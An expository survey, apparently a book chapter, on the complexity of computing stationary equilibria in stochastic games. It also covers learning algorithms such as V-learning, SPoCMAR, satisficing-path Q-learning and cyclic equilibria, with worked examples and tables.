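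In a generalized circuit, a gate's output can feed back into its own input through other gates, so a computer can't always evaluate the gates one after another as it would in an ordinary circuit. For example, a node that has to equal 1 minus itself must hold 1/2. Every generalized circuit has a solution, but Aviad Rubinstein proved that for some fixed tolerance, even finding an approximate solution is PPAD-complete. The problem is therefore PPAD-hard, but no harder than approximating a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game.

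Daskalakis and colleagues turn each gate into a small group of states. In each state, one agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the probability of action 1 represents the number at a node. The payoffs and transitions give the agent at the gate's output an incentive to choose the probability that the gate requires. This agent's actions can lead to the states for the gate's inputs, so the value of its actions depends on the action probabilities in those states. A change in an input can therefore change the best action at the output.

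If a chain of gates leads from a node back to itself, a stationary policy has the same unknown probability at both ends of the chain, as in the guessing game. An equilibrium therefore has to satisfy the whole circuit at once, so computing one also solves the circuit.

The construction would be simpler if every state had its own agent. With only two agents, each receives payoffs from many gates, and a payoff that creates the right incentive at one gate can create the wrong one at another. To avoid these conflicts, Daskalakis and colleagues first rewrite the circuit so that they can divide its nodes between two agents.

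An approximate equilibrium can occasionally use a bad action, and removing the bad actions can increase the error from ε to 6√(ε/(1 − γ)). With γ = 1/2, keeping the new error below 0.01 requires ε to be below about 0.0000014.

### Exact equilibria and the number of agents

Hansen and Nie give a simpler proof of hardness for two agents who take turns. They start from a problem called Pure-Circuit, where each node is 0, 1 or undecided. This problem remains hard when the nodes are split into two groups and each node interacts only with nodes in the other group, so each agent can control one group. With payoffs between 0 and 1, finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any error below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006. This does not rule out a fast method with an error of, say, 0.01.

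They also prove that finding an exact stationary equilibrium in these two-agent games is PPAD-complete. If the numbers that define the game are rational, some stationary equilibrium has only rational probabilities, so a computer can represent it exactly.

The proof uses a shortcut that works only with two agents. In a state where the second agent moves, the first agent's value is a weighted average of the values it gets from the second agent's best actions, so the average can be anywhere between the lowest and highest of those values. An algorithm can look for a suitable number in this range and then work out the probabilities with which the second agent chooses each action. With three agents, the same probabilities have to give the right values for both agents who are not moving.

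Hansen and Nie construct three-agent games, also turn-based, whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities. They prove that computing a stationary equilibrium exactly is SQRT-SUM-hard in games with four agents, as is finding the best randomised memoryless policy when an agent cannot see the state.

### One agent in control of every transition

In all these hard games, control switches between agents, and the CCEs reduce to Nash equilibria. Farina and colleagues proved in July 2026 that approximating a stationary CCE is still PPAD-complete when one agent controls every transition and both agents affect the payoffs. This holds even if each agent has only two actions.

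The guessing game is one such game. Its stationary CCEs include plans that are not Nash equilibria. For instance, a public coin toss at each step could determine both the controller's action, leave or stay, and the guesser's matching guess. The guesser is then right every time, instead of half the time. But in every stationary CCE, the guesser guesses "leave" with probability exactly 1/2. If the probability were higher, the controller would do best to stay forever, and if it were lower, the controller would do best to leave at once. In either case, a guesser who knew this would change its guesses. The controller's probability of leaving can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

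Farina and colleagues use the guesser's probabilities to represent the nodes of a Pure-Circuit. A probability of at most 1/4 stands for 0, one of at least 3/4 stands for 1, and anything in between is undecided. Each node has its own room, and the payoffs in every room are those of the guessing game. The gates differ only in where the controller's actions lead:

| Gate | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
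|---|---|---|
| NOT | The input's room | A fixed payoff of 1/2 |
| OR | A fixed payoff of 21/64 | One of the two inputs' rooms, at random |
| PURIFY, first output | A fixed payoff of 89/128 | The input's room |
| PURIFY, second output | A fixed payoff of 39/128 | The input's room |

The main construction uses γ = 1/16, so the value of a room depends mostly on the next guess there. If the input of a NOT gate is 0, its room is worth at most 19/64 to the controller. This is less than 1/2, so the controller prefers action 1 at the output. If the input is 1, its room is worth at least 45/64, and the controller prefers action 0.

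The guesser then has to copy the controller. Suppose the controller plays action 1 with probability at least 15/16, but the guesser guesses it with probability at most 3/4. Their actions then match with probability at most 13/16, even if a coordinator advises them. If the guesser always guessed 1 in this room, it would match with probability at least 15/16. It would gain at least 0.117 immediately, after multiplying by 1 − γ, and lose at most γ, or 0.0625, at later steps. A plan with these probabilities is therefore not a CCE.

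The PURIFY gate is needed because leaving every node undecided would satisfy all the NOT and OR gates. The PURIFY gate's two outputs compare the same input with different fixed payoffs. The first output is 0 if the guesser's probability at the input is at most 2/3, and the second is 1 if that probability is at least 1/3. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one output is decided.

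The hardness depends on both agents affecting the payoffs. If one agent controlled the transitions and only the other affected the payoffs, an algorithm could find an equilibrium in polynomial time by choosing the second agent's actions state by state and then solving a Markov decision process for the controller.

### Errors in every state and errors on average

The hardness results so far are for equilibria in which an agent can gain only a little by deviating, whatever the starting state. Economists call such equilibria "perfect". A weaker requirement is that the gain be small on average over the starting states, which could allow large gains from a few of them.

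Suppose a game has 1,000 equally likely starting states, and no agent can gain more than 0.001 on average by changing its policy. An agent could still gain as much as 1 from one of those states. To guarantee a gain of at most 0.001 from every state, the average would have to be at most 0.000001. Daskalakis and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that finding stationary policies that limit only the average gain is still PPAD-hard when the permitted average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of states.

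A fixed average error allows some of the gates in the circuit to fail, so the proof needs a circuit problem that remains hard when they do. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that such a problem exists. The conjecture is called PCP-for-PPAD, after the PCP theorem about NP-complete problems. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states a version for circuits in which each node feeds into at most two gate inputs. Under this version of the conjecture, there is a fixed tolerance and a fixed fraction for which it is PPAD-hard to find an assignment where at most that fraction of the gates fail.

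The fraction has to be small. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit fractions above which particular versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

| Who controls the transitions | Small error from every starting state | Small error on average over starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in turn | Hard at a fixed error | Hard at an error proportional to 1/n, and at a fixed error if PCP-for-PPAD is true |
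| One agent throughout | Hard at a fixed error | Hard at an error that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game, and at a fixed error if PCP-for-PPAD is true |

OpenAI has since announced a proof of PCP-for-PPAD in a 2026 preprint, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) cite in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that the proof covers the original, stronger form of the conjecture, in which the circuit can be only slightly larger than the problem it encodes.

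Daskalakis and colleagues need only the weaker form, for generalized circuits, while Farina and colleagues need a version for Pure-Circuit. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that the two versions are equivalent. OpenAI's proof, if correct, therefore removes the condition from both entries in the last column of the table. Panageas and colleagues still state their result for a fixed error as conditional on the conjecture.

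When one agent controls every transition, the average requirement raises a further problem. A guesser who ignores the coordinator may gain in some rooms but lose in others where the advice was helping it match the controller, and the losses can cancel the gains in the average. Farina and colleagues therefore give the controller a small bonus when its action differs from the guesser's. If coordination hides a failure to copy, the controller can now gain by drawing its action independently.

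### Counting steps

All these results concern stationary policies. If policies can also depend on the time step, a computer can find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) by backward induction from a finite horizon.

With discounting, the computer can ignore everything after about

H = ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ)

steps, at a cost of at most ε per unit of payoff. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, H is about 46. At the last of these steps there is no future to consider, so each state is a one-shot game with known payoffs. A linear program finds a CCE for it and gives each agent's value. These values are known numbers at step 45, where each state is again a one-shot game, and so on back to the first step.

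With ten states, this takes 460 linear programs. The resulting time-dependent plan has 46 rules per state instead of one, but it is much easier to find. After step 46, the agents can do anything.

In the guessing game, working backwards gives the following totals, counted from the next step and not multiplied by 1 − γ:

| Steps left | Controller's later payoffs if it stays | Later payoffs if it leaves | Controller's choice |
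|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Stay (a tie) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | Leave |
| 3 | 1.45 | 0.95 | Stay |
| 4 | 1.305 | 1.355 | Leave |
| 5 | 2.22 | 1.72 | Stay |

The guesser knows how many steps are left and always guesses right. With two steps left, for instance, it guesses "leave", which gives the controller 1 immediately, so it is worthwhile for the controller to stay when three steps are left. The choices keep alternating however far away the deadline is. In a zero-sum game, the values would instead converge as the deadline moved further away, and give a stationary policy.

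Without a deadline, the same alternation is an exact equilibrium. The controller leaves at odd steps and stays at even ones, and the guesser guesses these moves. The controller therefore leaves at step 1 and earns 0.55. If it stayed forever, the guesser would guess "stay" at every even step, and the controller would earn only 0.526.

For a single agent, the matching argument from the machine problem converts any time-dependent policy into a stationary one with the same occupancy measure. In this game, both agents leave the room after step 1, so the matching stationary policies are for the controller to always leave and for the other agent to always guess "leave". These policies give both agents the same payoffs as the original ones, but the controller could now earn 1 by staying forever. The conversion preserves the payoffs when everyone follows the plan, but it can change what an agent would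 earn by deviating.

Counting steps is less helpful for finding a Nash equilibrium. If agents move simultaneously, working backwards requires computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game at every state and step, which is PPAD-hard in general. If they take turns, each calculation only requires choosing one agent's best action.

### Learning without knowing the game

Working backwards requires knowing the payoffs and transition probabilities. Agents who don't know them have to learn from trial runs, and their learning algorithms can produce different classes of policies.

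V-learning, which several research groups developed in 2021, produces general policies. For each state and step, every agent keeps a value estimate and runs a bandit routine, which repeatedly picks an action, sees only that action's payoff, and gradually favours actions that have done well. The routine's regret over T choices grows roughly like √T.

At each step of a trial run, the agent draws an action from the routine for the current state and step. It then gives the routine the sum of the payoff it receives and its estimate for the next state. It also moves its estimate for the current state part of the way towards this sum plus a bonus, which encourages exploration and shrinks with repeated visits. The agents do not need to see each other's actions or communicate.

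The routines at earlier steps learn from estimates for later steps, and these estimates keep changing during training. To achieve the estimated values, the agents have to combine each early choice with later choices from the same period of training. They use shared random bits to pick one of the trial runs. Then they pick an earlier visit to the current state, act as they would have acted then, and continue from the run that contained that visit.

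The number of the current run is a memory state. Two histories can reach the same state at the same step with different run numbers, and the agents may then act differently, so V-learning outputs a general policy.

Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm, SPoCMAR, outputs a time-dependent policy instead of a stationary one. It learns the rules for the last step first, fixes them, and then works backward one step at a time. Because the rules for later steps no longer change while an earlier step is being learned, the output doesn't have to record when in training a choice was made.

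The agents must reach a state before they can learn what to do there. SPoCMAR therefore keeps a collection of earlier policies, called a policy cover, that visit different states with a reasonable probability. It proceeds in stages:

1. For each step h, starting with the last, the agents follow a policy from the cover until step h and then use their bandit routines. They also do this with a policy that acts completely at random.
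2. For each state that they can reach often enough, they average the payoffs they received plus the estimated value of the next state. States that they have not yet learned to reach get the highest possible value, which gives the agents a reason to look for them.
3. The new rule for a state picks at random one of the visits to it during this stage and repeats the joint action from that visit.
4. The agents run the complete new policy many times. If it often reaches a state and step that earlier policies did not, it joins the cover and a new stage begins. Otherwise, the algorithm stops and outputs this policy.

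Each new stage requires at least one new combination of state and step, so with ten states and 46 steps there can be at most 461 stages.

To repeat a joint action without communicating, each agent stores its own action from every visit, and the agents use a shared random number to pick the same visit to repeat. V-learning needs shared randomness only when the agents carry out its final policy, but SPoCMAR also needs it during training, when the agents follow policies from the cover.

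Both algorithms avoid a problem with earlier methods for learning time-dependent policies, which needed a number of trial runs that grew exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions in each state, whereas SPoCMAR's bound depends only on the largest number of actions that any one agent has. For a discounted game, the number of trial runs is at most of order

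n³ m/((1 − γ)¹⁰ ε³),

apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of states and m the largest number of actions. This is polynomial but can still be enormous. For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 2 × 10¹⁹ runs. The bound is a guarantee for the worst case, so it does not mean that every game needs that many.

Neither algorithm can guarantee a small error from every state, because the agents may never reach some states and so cannot learn about them. It is therefore natural to compare the algorithms' plans with stationary plans that only need a small error on average from the start. If the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, finding such a stationary plan to within a fixed error is PPAD-hard, even for agents who know the whole game.

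### One random draw at the start

Farina and colleagues point out another way to make the problem easy when one agent controls every transition. A random seed, drawn once before the first step, can determine a stationary policy for each agent, and the agents follow these policies for the whole game.

To find suitable policies, the agents can play many practice rounds and change their stationary policies after each one. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the controller's payoff is linear in its occupancy measure. The controller's policy alone determines how often the game visits each state, so any other agent's payoff is linear in its own action probabilities. Every agent therefore faces a sequence of linear problems, for which efficient low-regret learning methods exist. If the seed then picks a practice round at random and the agents repeat their policies from it, the result is an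 approximate CCE.

The seed can coordinate what agents do in different states and on different visits to the same state. A stationary correlated rule cannot do this, because it makes a new random draw at every visit.

For example, suppose the controller chooses between rooms A and B, and the other agent then decides whether to be generous. The controller earns 3 if the other agent is generous in room A, 2 if it is generous in room B, and nothing otherwise. The other agent's payoff is always zero. Before the game, a fair coin toss determines which of two plans the agents follow. If it lands heads, the controller goes to A, and the other agent is generous only in A. If it lands tails, the controller goes to B, and the other agent is generous only in B.

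The controller earns 2.5 on average by following the plan. If it committed in advance to always choosing A, the other agent would be generous only half the time, and the controller would earn 1.5. Always choosing B would earn it 1, so the plan is a CCE.

The stationary rule with the same occupancy measure as the plan still has the controller pick each room half the time. Under the plan, the controller visits A only after heads and B only after tails, and the other agent is generous in whichever room the controller visits. The stationary rule therefore makes the other agent generous in both rooms every time. The controller still earns 2.5 by following the rule, but it could earn 3 by always choosing A, so the rule is not a CCE.

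The seed is a form of memory, even though nothing in the game changes it. If the agents store their policies from 1,000 practice rounds, they need ten bits to record which round the seed selected.

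## Independent learners that search among stationary policies

V-learning and SPoCMAR, the learning algorithms in the last section, use shared random numbers, and neither produces stationary policies. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) studies agents that aim for a stationary Nash equilibrium without shared random numbers. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own payoffs, but never the other agents' actions. It doesn't know the payoffs or transition probabilities beforehand, and it has no coordinator. Researchers call such agents independent learners.

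Yongacoglu and his co-authors prove that when the agents' roles are interchangeable, a form of trial and error brings them close to an equilibrium and keeps them there most of the time. The proof depends on restricting the agents to stationary policies, because this leaves each agent a finite set of policies to search and makes testing a policy an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

### A grid of policies

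With two states and two actions, a stationary policy is a pair of probabilities, one for choosing the first action in each state. The possible policies therefore form a square. Because the square is compact (closed and bounded) and an agent's expected discounted total changes continuously with the probabilities, an agent loses little by using only the policies on a fine grid. With steps of 0.1, there are 11 probabilities for each state and 121 policies for each agent, or 14,641 combinations for two agents. For any ε above zero, a fine enough grid contains an ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy, whatever the starting state.

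A grid of general policies would be far too large to search. A general policy for ten decisions has 699,050 rules, as counted in the first section, so a grid with steps of 0.1 would contain 11 to the power 699,050 policies.

The restriction also lets an agent learn how good a policy is. Because the other agents follow stationary policies, the agent faces a Markov decision process and can use Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this works only while the others keep their policies fixed. If they are learning too, the agent's data come from a series of different problems, and its estimates may not converge to anything useful.

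The grid has to include randomised policies. In matching pennies, there are four combinations of deterministic policies, and in each of them the losing agent could win 1 per round instead of losing 1 by switching policies, so none is an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 2, measured in payoff per round. A grid with steps of 0.1 contains the exact equilibrium, where both agents toss a fair coin. A grid with steps of one third omits it, and even in that grid's best combinations, one agent can gain 4/9 per round by switching policies. The grid must therefore suit the game, which the agents don't know in advance.

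### Satisficing

A satisficing agent keeps its policy whenever that policy is within ε of a best response in every state. If the policy is not, the agent is dissatisfied and may switch to any policy, including a worse one. A satisficing path is a sequence of joint policies in which every agent obeys this rule. Best-response dynamics, where a dissatisfied agent always moves to a best response, are a special case.

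Matching pennies shows why the extra freedom is useful. Suppose both agents always show heads. Agent 1 wants the coins to match, so it is satisfied and agent 2 is not. If dissatisfied agents always best-respond, agent 2 switches to tails, agent 1 then does the same, and the cycle never ends. Agent 2 could instead show heads with probability 0.4. It would still be dissatisfied, because it would earn 0.2 per round when it could earn 1. Agent 1 would now lose 0.2 per round when it could gain 0.2, so for a small ε it would be dissatisfied too. Both agents would then be free to change, and they could move directly to tossing fair coins.

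Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that in every two-agent stochastic game, a satisficing path leads from any pair of stationary policies to an ε-equilibrium in at most two steps. If both agents are satisfied, their policies already form an ε-equilibrium. If neither is satisfied, both can switch to an equilibrium in one step. In the remaining case, only one agent, say agent 1, is satisfied.

If agent 2 has a policy that would leave both agents dissatisfied, it can adopt that policy, and both can then jump, as happened in matching pennies. If it has no such policy, it can move gradually from its present policy towards a best response. Its possible gain from switching falls continuously from above ε to zero, and agent 2 stops as soon as the gain equals ε. Agent 1 was satisfied at every earlier point, so by continuity it is satisfied here too, and the agents have reached an ε-equilibrium. In the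 prisoner's dilemma, for example, agent 1 is satisfied with defecting whatever agent 2 does. If agent 2 starts out cooperating and ε = 0.1 per round, it can gradually reduce its probability of cooperating and stop at 0.1.

This argument doesn't carry over to a grid, because the point at which agent 2 should stop may lie between two grid points.

The proof for symmetric games avoids this problem and allows any number of agents. In a symmetric game, all agents have the same available actions, and swapping two agents' actions swaps their payoffs and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Two agents with the same policy therefore earn the same, so either both are satisfied or neither is.

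The path builds a group of agents with identical policies, starting from any one agent and those that already share its policy. If the group is satisfied but an agent outside it is not, that agent copies the group's policy. If the group is dissatisfied, all its members copy an agent outside it. Either way the group grows. Once it includes everyone, the agents are either all satisfied, and so in an ε-equilibrium, or all dissatisfied, and can jump to one. With ten agents, this takes at most nine rounds of copying and one jump. If the agents share a grid that contains an ε-equilibrium, the whole path stays on that grid, because they only copy policies or jump to an equilibrium.

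### The algorithm

The agents couldn't carry out these constructions themselves, since they see neither each other's policies nor the equilibrium they are supposed to jump to. But on a finite grid they can find a path by chance. The algorithm divides time into long exploration phases, a technique that Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced for repeated one-shot games. In each phase, every agent does the following:

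1. It follows one policy from its grid throughout the phase.
2. After each step, it updates its estimate of Q for the state s and action a that have just occurred: Q(s, a) ← (1 − 1/n) Q(s, a) + (1/n) [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]. Here n is the number of times this pair has occurred in the phase, r is the payoff, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over actions b.
3. It also estimates the value of its own policy: V(s) ← (1 − 1/m) V(s) + (1/m) [r + γV(s′)], where m counts visits to the state.
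4. At the end of the phase, it tests whether V(s) ≥ max Q(s, a) − ε − d in every state. The small number d allows for errors in the estimates.
5. If the policy passes, the agent keeps it. If not, the agent draws a new policy uniformly from the grid with some probability e, and otherwise uses another rule, such as taking a small step towards a best response.
6. It resets its estimates and starts the next phase.

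If the estimates were exact, the agents would eventually reach an ε-equilibrium with probability one and never leave it. The random draws have a positive probability of following a satisficing path to an ε-equilibrium from any combination of policies on the grid. Because there are finitely many combinations, there is a number L and a probability p > 0 such that the agents arrive within L phases with probability at least p, wherever they start. The probability that they have not arrived after ML phases is therefore at most (1 − p)ᴹ, which shrinks to zero as M grows.

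Estimation errors can make the agents leave an equilibrium. Longer phases make this rarer without much reducing the chance that the agents return. For example, if the agents reach an equilibrium with probability at least 0.01 in each period and leave with probability at most 0.0001, they spend at least 99% of periods there in the long run.

The convergence theorem covers symmetric games in which the agents can get from any state to any other by some sequence of joint actions. All agents must run the algorithm on the same grid. The grid must contain an ε-equilibrium, and each policy on it must give every action positive probability, so that the agents keep trying all their actions. The allowance d must be positive and below a threshold that depends on the game. Under these conditions, for any ψ > 0, if the phases are long enough, the agents are at an ε-equilibrium with probability at least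 1 − ψ in every sufficiently late phase.

The threshold for d is the smallest nonzero difference between ε and the amount an agent could gain in some state by leaving its current policy, over all combinations on the grid. If the estimates are accurate enough, this threshold ensures that the test never accepts a policy that falls short by more than ε. A finer grid gives the agents more policies to search and tends to lower the threshold, which means they also need longer phases.

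### How long the search takes

The theorem gives no upper bound on how long the agents may have to search. Suppose each agent has 121 policies and e is 1/2. A dissatisfied agent then draws any particular policy at random with probability 1/242. Two dissatisfied agents jump to a given combination with a probability of about 1 in 59,000 per phase, and ten do so with a probability of about 1 in 7 × 10²³. The search can be much faster if many combinations are ε-equilibria or if the agents' other rule guides them well.

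Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a symmetric game with two agents and two states. One state is a coordination game, and the agents tend to stay there if their actions match. The other is a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation returns them to the better state with probability 0.9 and any other outcome does so with probability 0.25. The discount factor was 0.8. Each agent's grid had steps of 0.01, adjusted to avoid probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Each agent therefore had up to 10,201 policies, which gives up to about 104 million combinations for the pair. Dissatisfied agents mostly took small steps towards a best response.

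| Phase | 1 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 250 trials at an ε-equilibrium | 5.6% | 35.6% | 72.8% | 86.0% | 91.2% |

Each phase lasted 50,000 steps, so a trial took 2.5 million steps even though the game was small. The margin was also fairly wide, since with ε = 2 an agent could be satisfied with a little over 80% of its best possible total in the prisoner's dilemma state and 85% in the coordination state.

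The hardness results in the last section don't conflict with the theorem, which guarantees that the agents will converge but not that they will do so in polynomial time.

### More agents, and agents without a common clock

The 2021 paper left open whether satisficing paths always exist with three or more agents and no symmetry. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proved that they do in one-shot games with finitely many actions, if agents count as satisfied only when they play exact best responses. To construct a path, the dissatisfied agents repeatedly choose policies that keep them dissatisfied and make at least one more agent dissatisfied. If everyone ends up dissatisfied, they can all switch to an equilibrium. If the dissatisfied agents can no longer do this while others are still satisfied, they move to an equilibrium among themselves, with the others'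 policies held fixed, and a continuity argument shows that the others remain satisfied. The path takes at most as many steps as there are agents.

This result suggests that learning algorithms should sometimes let agents make themselves worse off, since agents who only improve can cycle through the same strategies. But the proof does not cover a margin ε above zero, which learners with imperfect estimates need. It also relies on payoffs being linear in each agent's probabilities, which is true in one-shot games but not generally in games with several states. It therefore remained open whether every stochastic game with three or more agents has satisficing paths.

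Randomised policies are essential here too. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) describes a three-agent game with exactly one deterministic equilibrium. If exactly two agents are satisfied, the third can become satisfied only by making one of them dissatisfied, and no satisficing path of deterministic policies leads from such a point to the equilibrium.

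The 2021 algorithm also requires all agents to start and end their phases together. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) drops this requirement for weakly acyclic games. In these games, agents starting from any combination of deterministic stationary policies can reach a deterministic stationary equilibrium through some sequence of best responses, made by one agent at a time. Agents can therefore limit their search to deterministic policies, although they still occasionally try random actions to learn.

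Without a common clock, another agent may change its policy in the middle of a phase and make earlier data misleading. The original update gives the nth observation a weight of 1/n, so after 5,000 observations the next one moves the estimate only 0.02% of the way toward it. The new algorithm uses a fixed weight. With a weight of 0.08, an old estimate makes up less than 2% of the current one after 50 new observations.

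The agents also have inertia, meaning that a dissatisfied agent sometimes keeps its policy. This helps when two agents are trying to match each other's actions. If both always switch when their actions differ, their actions will still differ. If each instead keeps its policy with probability 0.2, exactly one switches 32% of the time, and their actions then match.

If the weights are small enough, the phases are long enough and phase lengths vary only within a limit, the probability that the agents are at an equilibrium can be made as close to 1 as desired at every late enough step. In a simulation with two agents and two states, the share of 500 trials at equilibrium rose from 26.4% at the start to 62.0% after 10,000 steps and 98.4% after 40,000. The agents reached equilibrium much faster than in the earlier simulation, but the search was much easier because they had only 16 combinations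 of deterministic policies, four of which were equilibria.

### When action values are not enough

The satisficing algorithm stores a policy and uses action values only to test it. Many other methods estimate action values and derive a policy from them. Deriving a policy this way works for a single agent, who can choose the action with the highest value. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) shows that it can fail even with only two agents who take turns and see everything.

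In their example, the agent whose turn it is can keep the turn or send it to the other agent:

| Turn | Action | Payoff to agent 1 | Payoff to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 | Send | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | Send | 0 | 0 |

The discount factor is 0.75. No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. If agent 1 sends, agent 2 does better to send the turn back so that it can earn 3 again. If agent 2 sends, agent 1 does better to keep. If agent 1 keeps, agent 2 does better to keep too, and if agent 2 keeps, agent 1 does better to send.

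The only stationary equilibrium is randomised. For agent 1 to randomise, keeping and sending must be worth the same to it. An agent that always keeps gets 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4, so both actions must be worth 4 on agent 1's turn. Sending gives no immediate reward, so agent 2's turn must be worth 4/0.75 ≈ 5.33 to agent 1. On that turn, agent 1 gets 3 + 0.75 × 5.33 = 7 if agent 2 keeps and 0.75 × 4 = 3 if it sends. The average is 5.33 if agent 2 sends with probability 5/12. By the same reasoning, agent 2 is willing to randomise only if agent 1 sends with probability 2/3.

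At this equilibrium, agent 2's two actions are both worth 4 to it, so its own action values are consistent with any probability of sending. Even exact action values for both agents don't determine that probability. Suppose agent 1's payoff for sending rises from 0 to 0.25, and its payoff when agent 2 keeps rises from 3 to 3.25. In the new equilibrium, agent 2 sends with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12, which lowers agent 1's value for agent 2's turn from 5.33 to 5. The lower value exactly offsets the higher payoffs, so every action value for both agents is the same as before.

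Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has such a counterpart, with the same action values but a different equilibrium. They note that a method might avoid the problem by also using state values, but they knew of no algorithm that did.

Value iteration, which repeatedly updates the values as in the Bellman equation, doesn't find the stationary equilibrium in this game. If it starts from zero, its choices settle into a cycle of five steps. Value iteration works backwards in time, so the agents have to play the cycle in reverse order:

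| Step in the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, if it has the turn | Send | Keep | Keep | Keep | Send |
| Agent 2, if it has the turn | Keep | Keep | Keep | Send | Send |

This cycle is an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by departing from it at any step. Zinkevich and colleagues call it a cyclic equilibrium. The policies depend on time, but each agent needs only a counter that runs from 1 to 5 to follow them. The values do not approach those of the stationary equilibrium, where agent 1's turn is worth 4 to agent 1, because in the cycle it is always worth at least 5.19.

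Zinkevich and colleagues also tried value iteration on random games. When the agents took turns, it settled on a stationary policy or a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of games. They also tested games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per agent. In 26% of these games, no version they tested found a stationary equilibrium. One version still converged to a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

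A policy grid can come close to the stationary equilibrium of the turn-taking game. With steps of 0.1, sending with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4 leaves each agent within 0.06 of a best response on either turn. Agents that reached this point would stay there if ε were slightly larger. But the game isn't symmetric, so the 2021 theorem doesn't guarantee that they would reach it.

### Zero-sum, potential and team games

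Most other convergence proofs for stationary policies rely on a property of the game that prevents learners from cycling:

| Games | What prevents cycling | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, two agents | Each update brings the values closer to a unique solution | The values of the game |
| Teams | The agents share one payoff, so an improvement for one is an improvement for all | A deterministic equilibrium |
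| Potential games | An agent's gain from changing its own policy also raises a common function, the potential | An equilibrium, often deterministic |

In two-agent zero-sum games, the learning method minimax-Q applies Shapley's operator to estimated values. It converges if every combination of state and actions keeps occurring, as *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) explains. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also requires each agent to observe the other's actions and solve a matrix game at every step. Later methods remove these requirements by changing policies and value estimates at different speeds, so that one is almost constant while the other adjusts. Shapley's method also extends to some zero-sum games with more agents. According to *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*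 (2023), it works if one central agent interacts separately with each of the others, but for other networks of interactions, computing a stationary equilibrium is intractable.

Martucci and colleagues cite a proof that agents in potential games can reach an equilibrium at a polynomial rate if each gradually adjusts its own action probabilities in the direction that raises its payoff. But few stochastic games have a potential. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026) note in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* that extending potentials from one-shot games to stochastic games takes strong assumptions. A stochastic game can lack a potential even if the game in each state has one, because an agent's action also affects which state comes next, and the agents may value that state differently.

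Teams and potential games with finitely many states are weakly acyclic, so the unsynchronised algorithm applies to both. In a team, a single agent's best response never lowers the shared total, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies to go through. Martucci and colleagues extend this work to agents that never stop exploring. Their agents evaluate the policy they use, including its random actions, whereas the earlier algorithms evaluate the best policy without exploration and need exploration to be rare.

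### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Once learners settle on a stationary ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by switching, even to a general policy.

The equilibrium may still be bad for every agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a single state, each agent cooperates less than 10% of the time in an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.1 per round. The satisficing algorithm would find such an equilibrium, as its theorem guarantees, but each agent would earn little more than 1 per round when both could earn 3.

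If the state also records what happened in the last round, a case that Martucci and colleagues study, stationary policies can include grim trigger. Depending on the discount factor and the amount of exploration, the only equilibrium may be constant defection or grim trigger, or both may be equilibria. If both are, the outcome can depend on how far the agents move towards a newly learned policy after each phase. Smaller moves favour the equilibrium with the larger differences between action values, which can be constant defection or grim trigger. The size of these moves, which many designers choose only to make learning more stable, can therefore affect whether the agents cooperate.

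Kiremitci and colleagues add a little communication to steer agents towards a good equilibrium. The agents try random combinations of deterministic stationary policies, and each agent broadcasts one bit, either "content" or "discontent". An agent that could gain more than its tolerance by switching policies always signals "discontent". Otherwise, it signals "content" with a probability that rises with its payoff. In the simplest version, this probability is ξ^(C − U), where U is the agent's payoff, C is an upper limit on payoffs, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1.

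The probability that all agents are content is the product of these terms, so it depends on the sum of their payoffs. With C = 5 and ξ = 1/2, two agents who earn 3 each under grim trigger are both content with probability 1/16. If they earn 1 each by defecting, the probability is 1/256. The agents then commit to the combination they used most often while all were content, which is likely to be the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

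This method requires a lot of exploration. With ten states and two actions, each agent has 1,024 deterministic stationary policies, so two agents have about a million combinations to try. The method also needs a deterministic equilibrium within the agents' tolerances. Matching pennies has none unless the tolerances are large.

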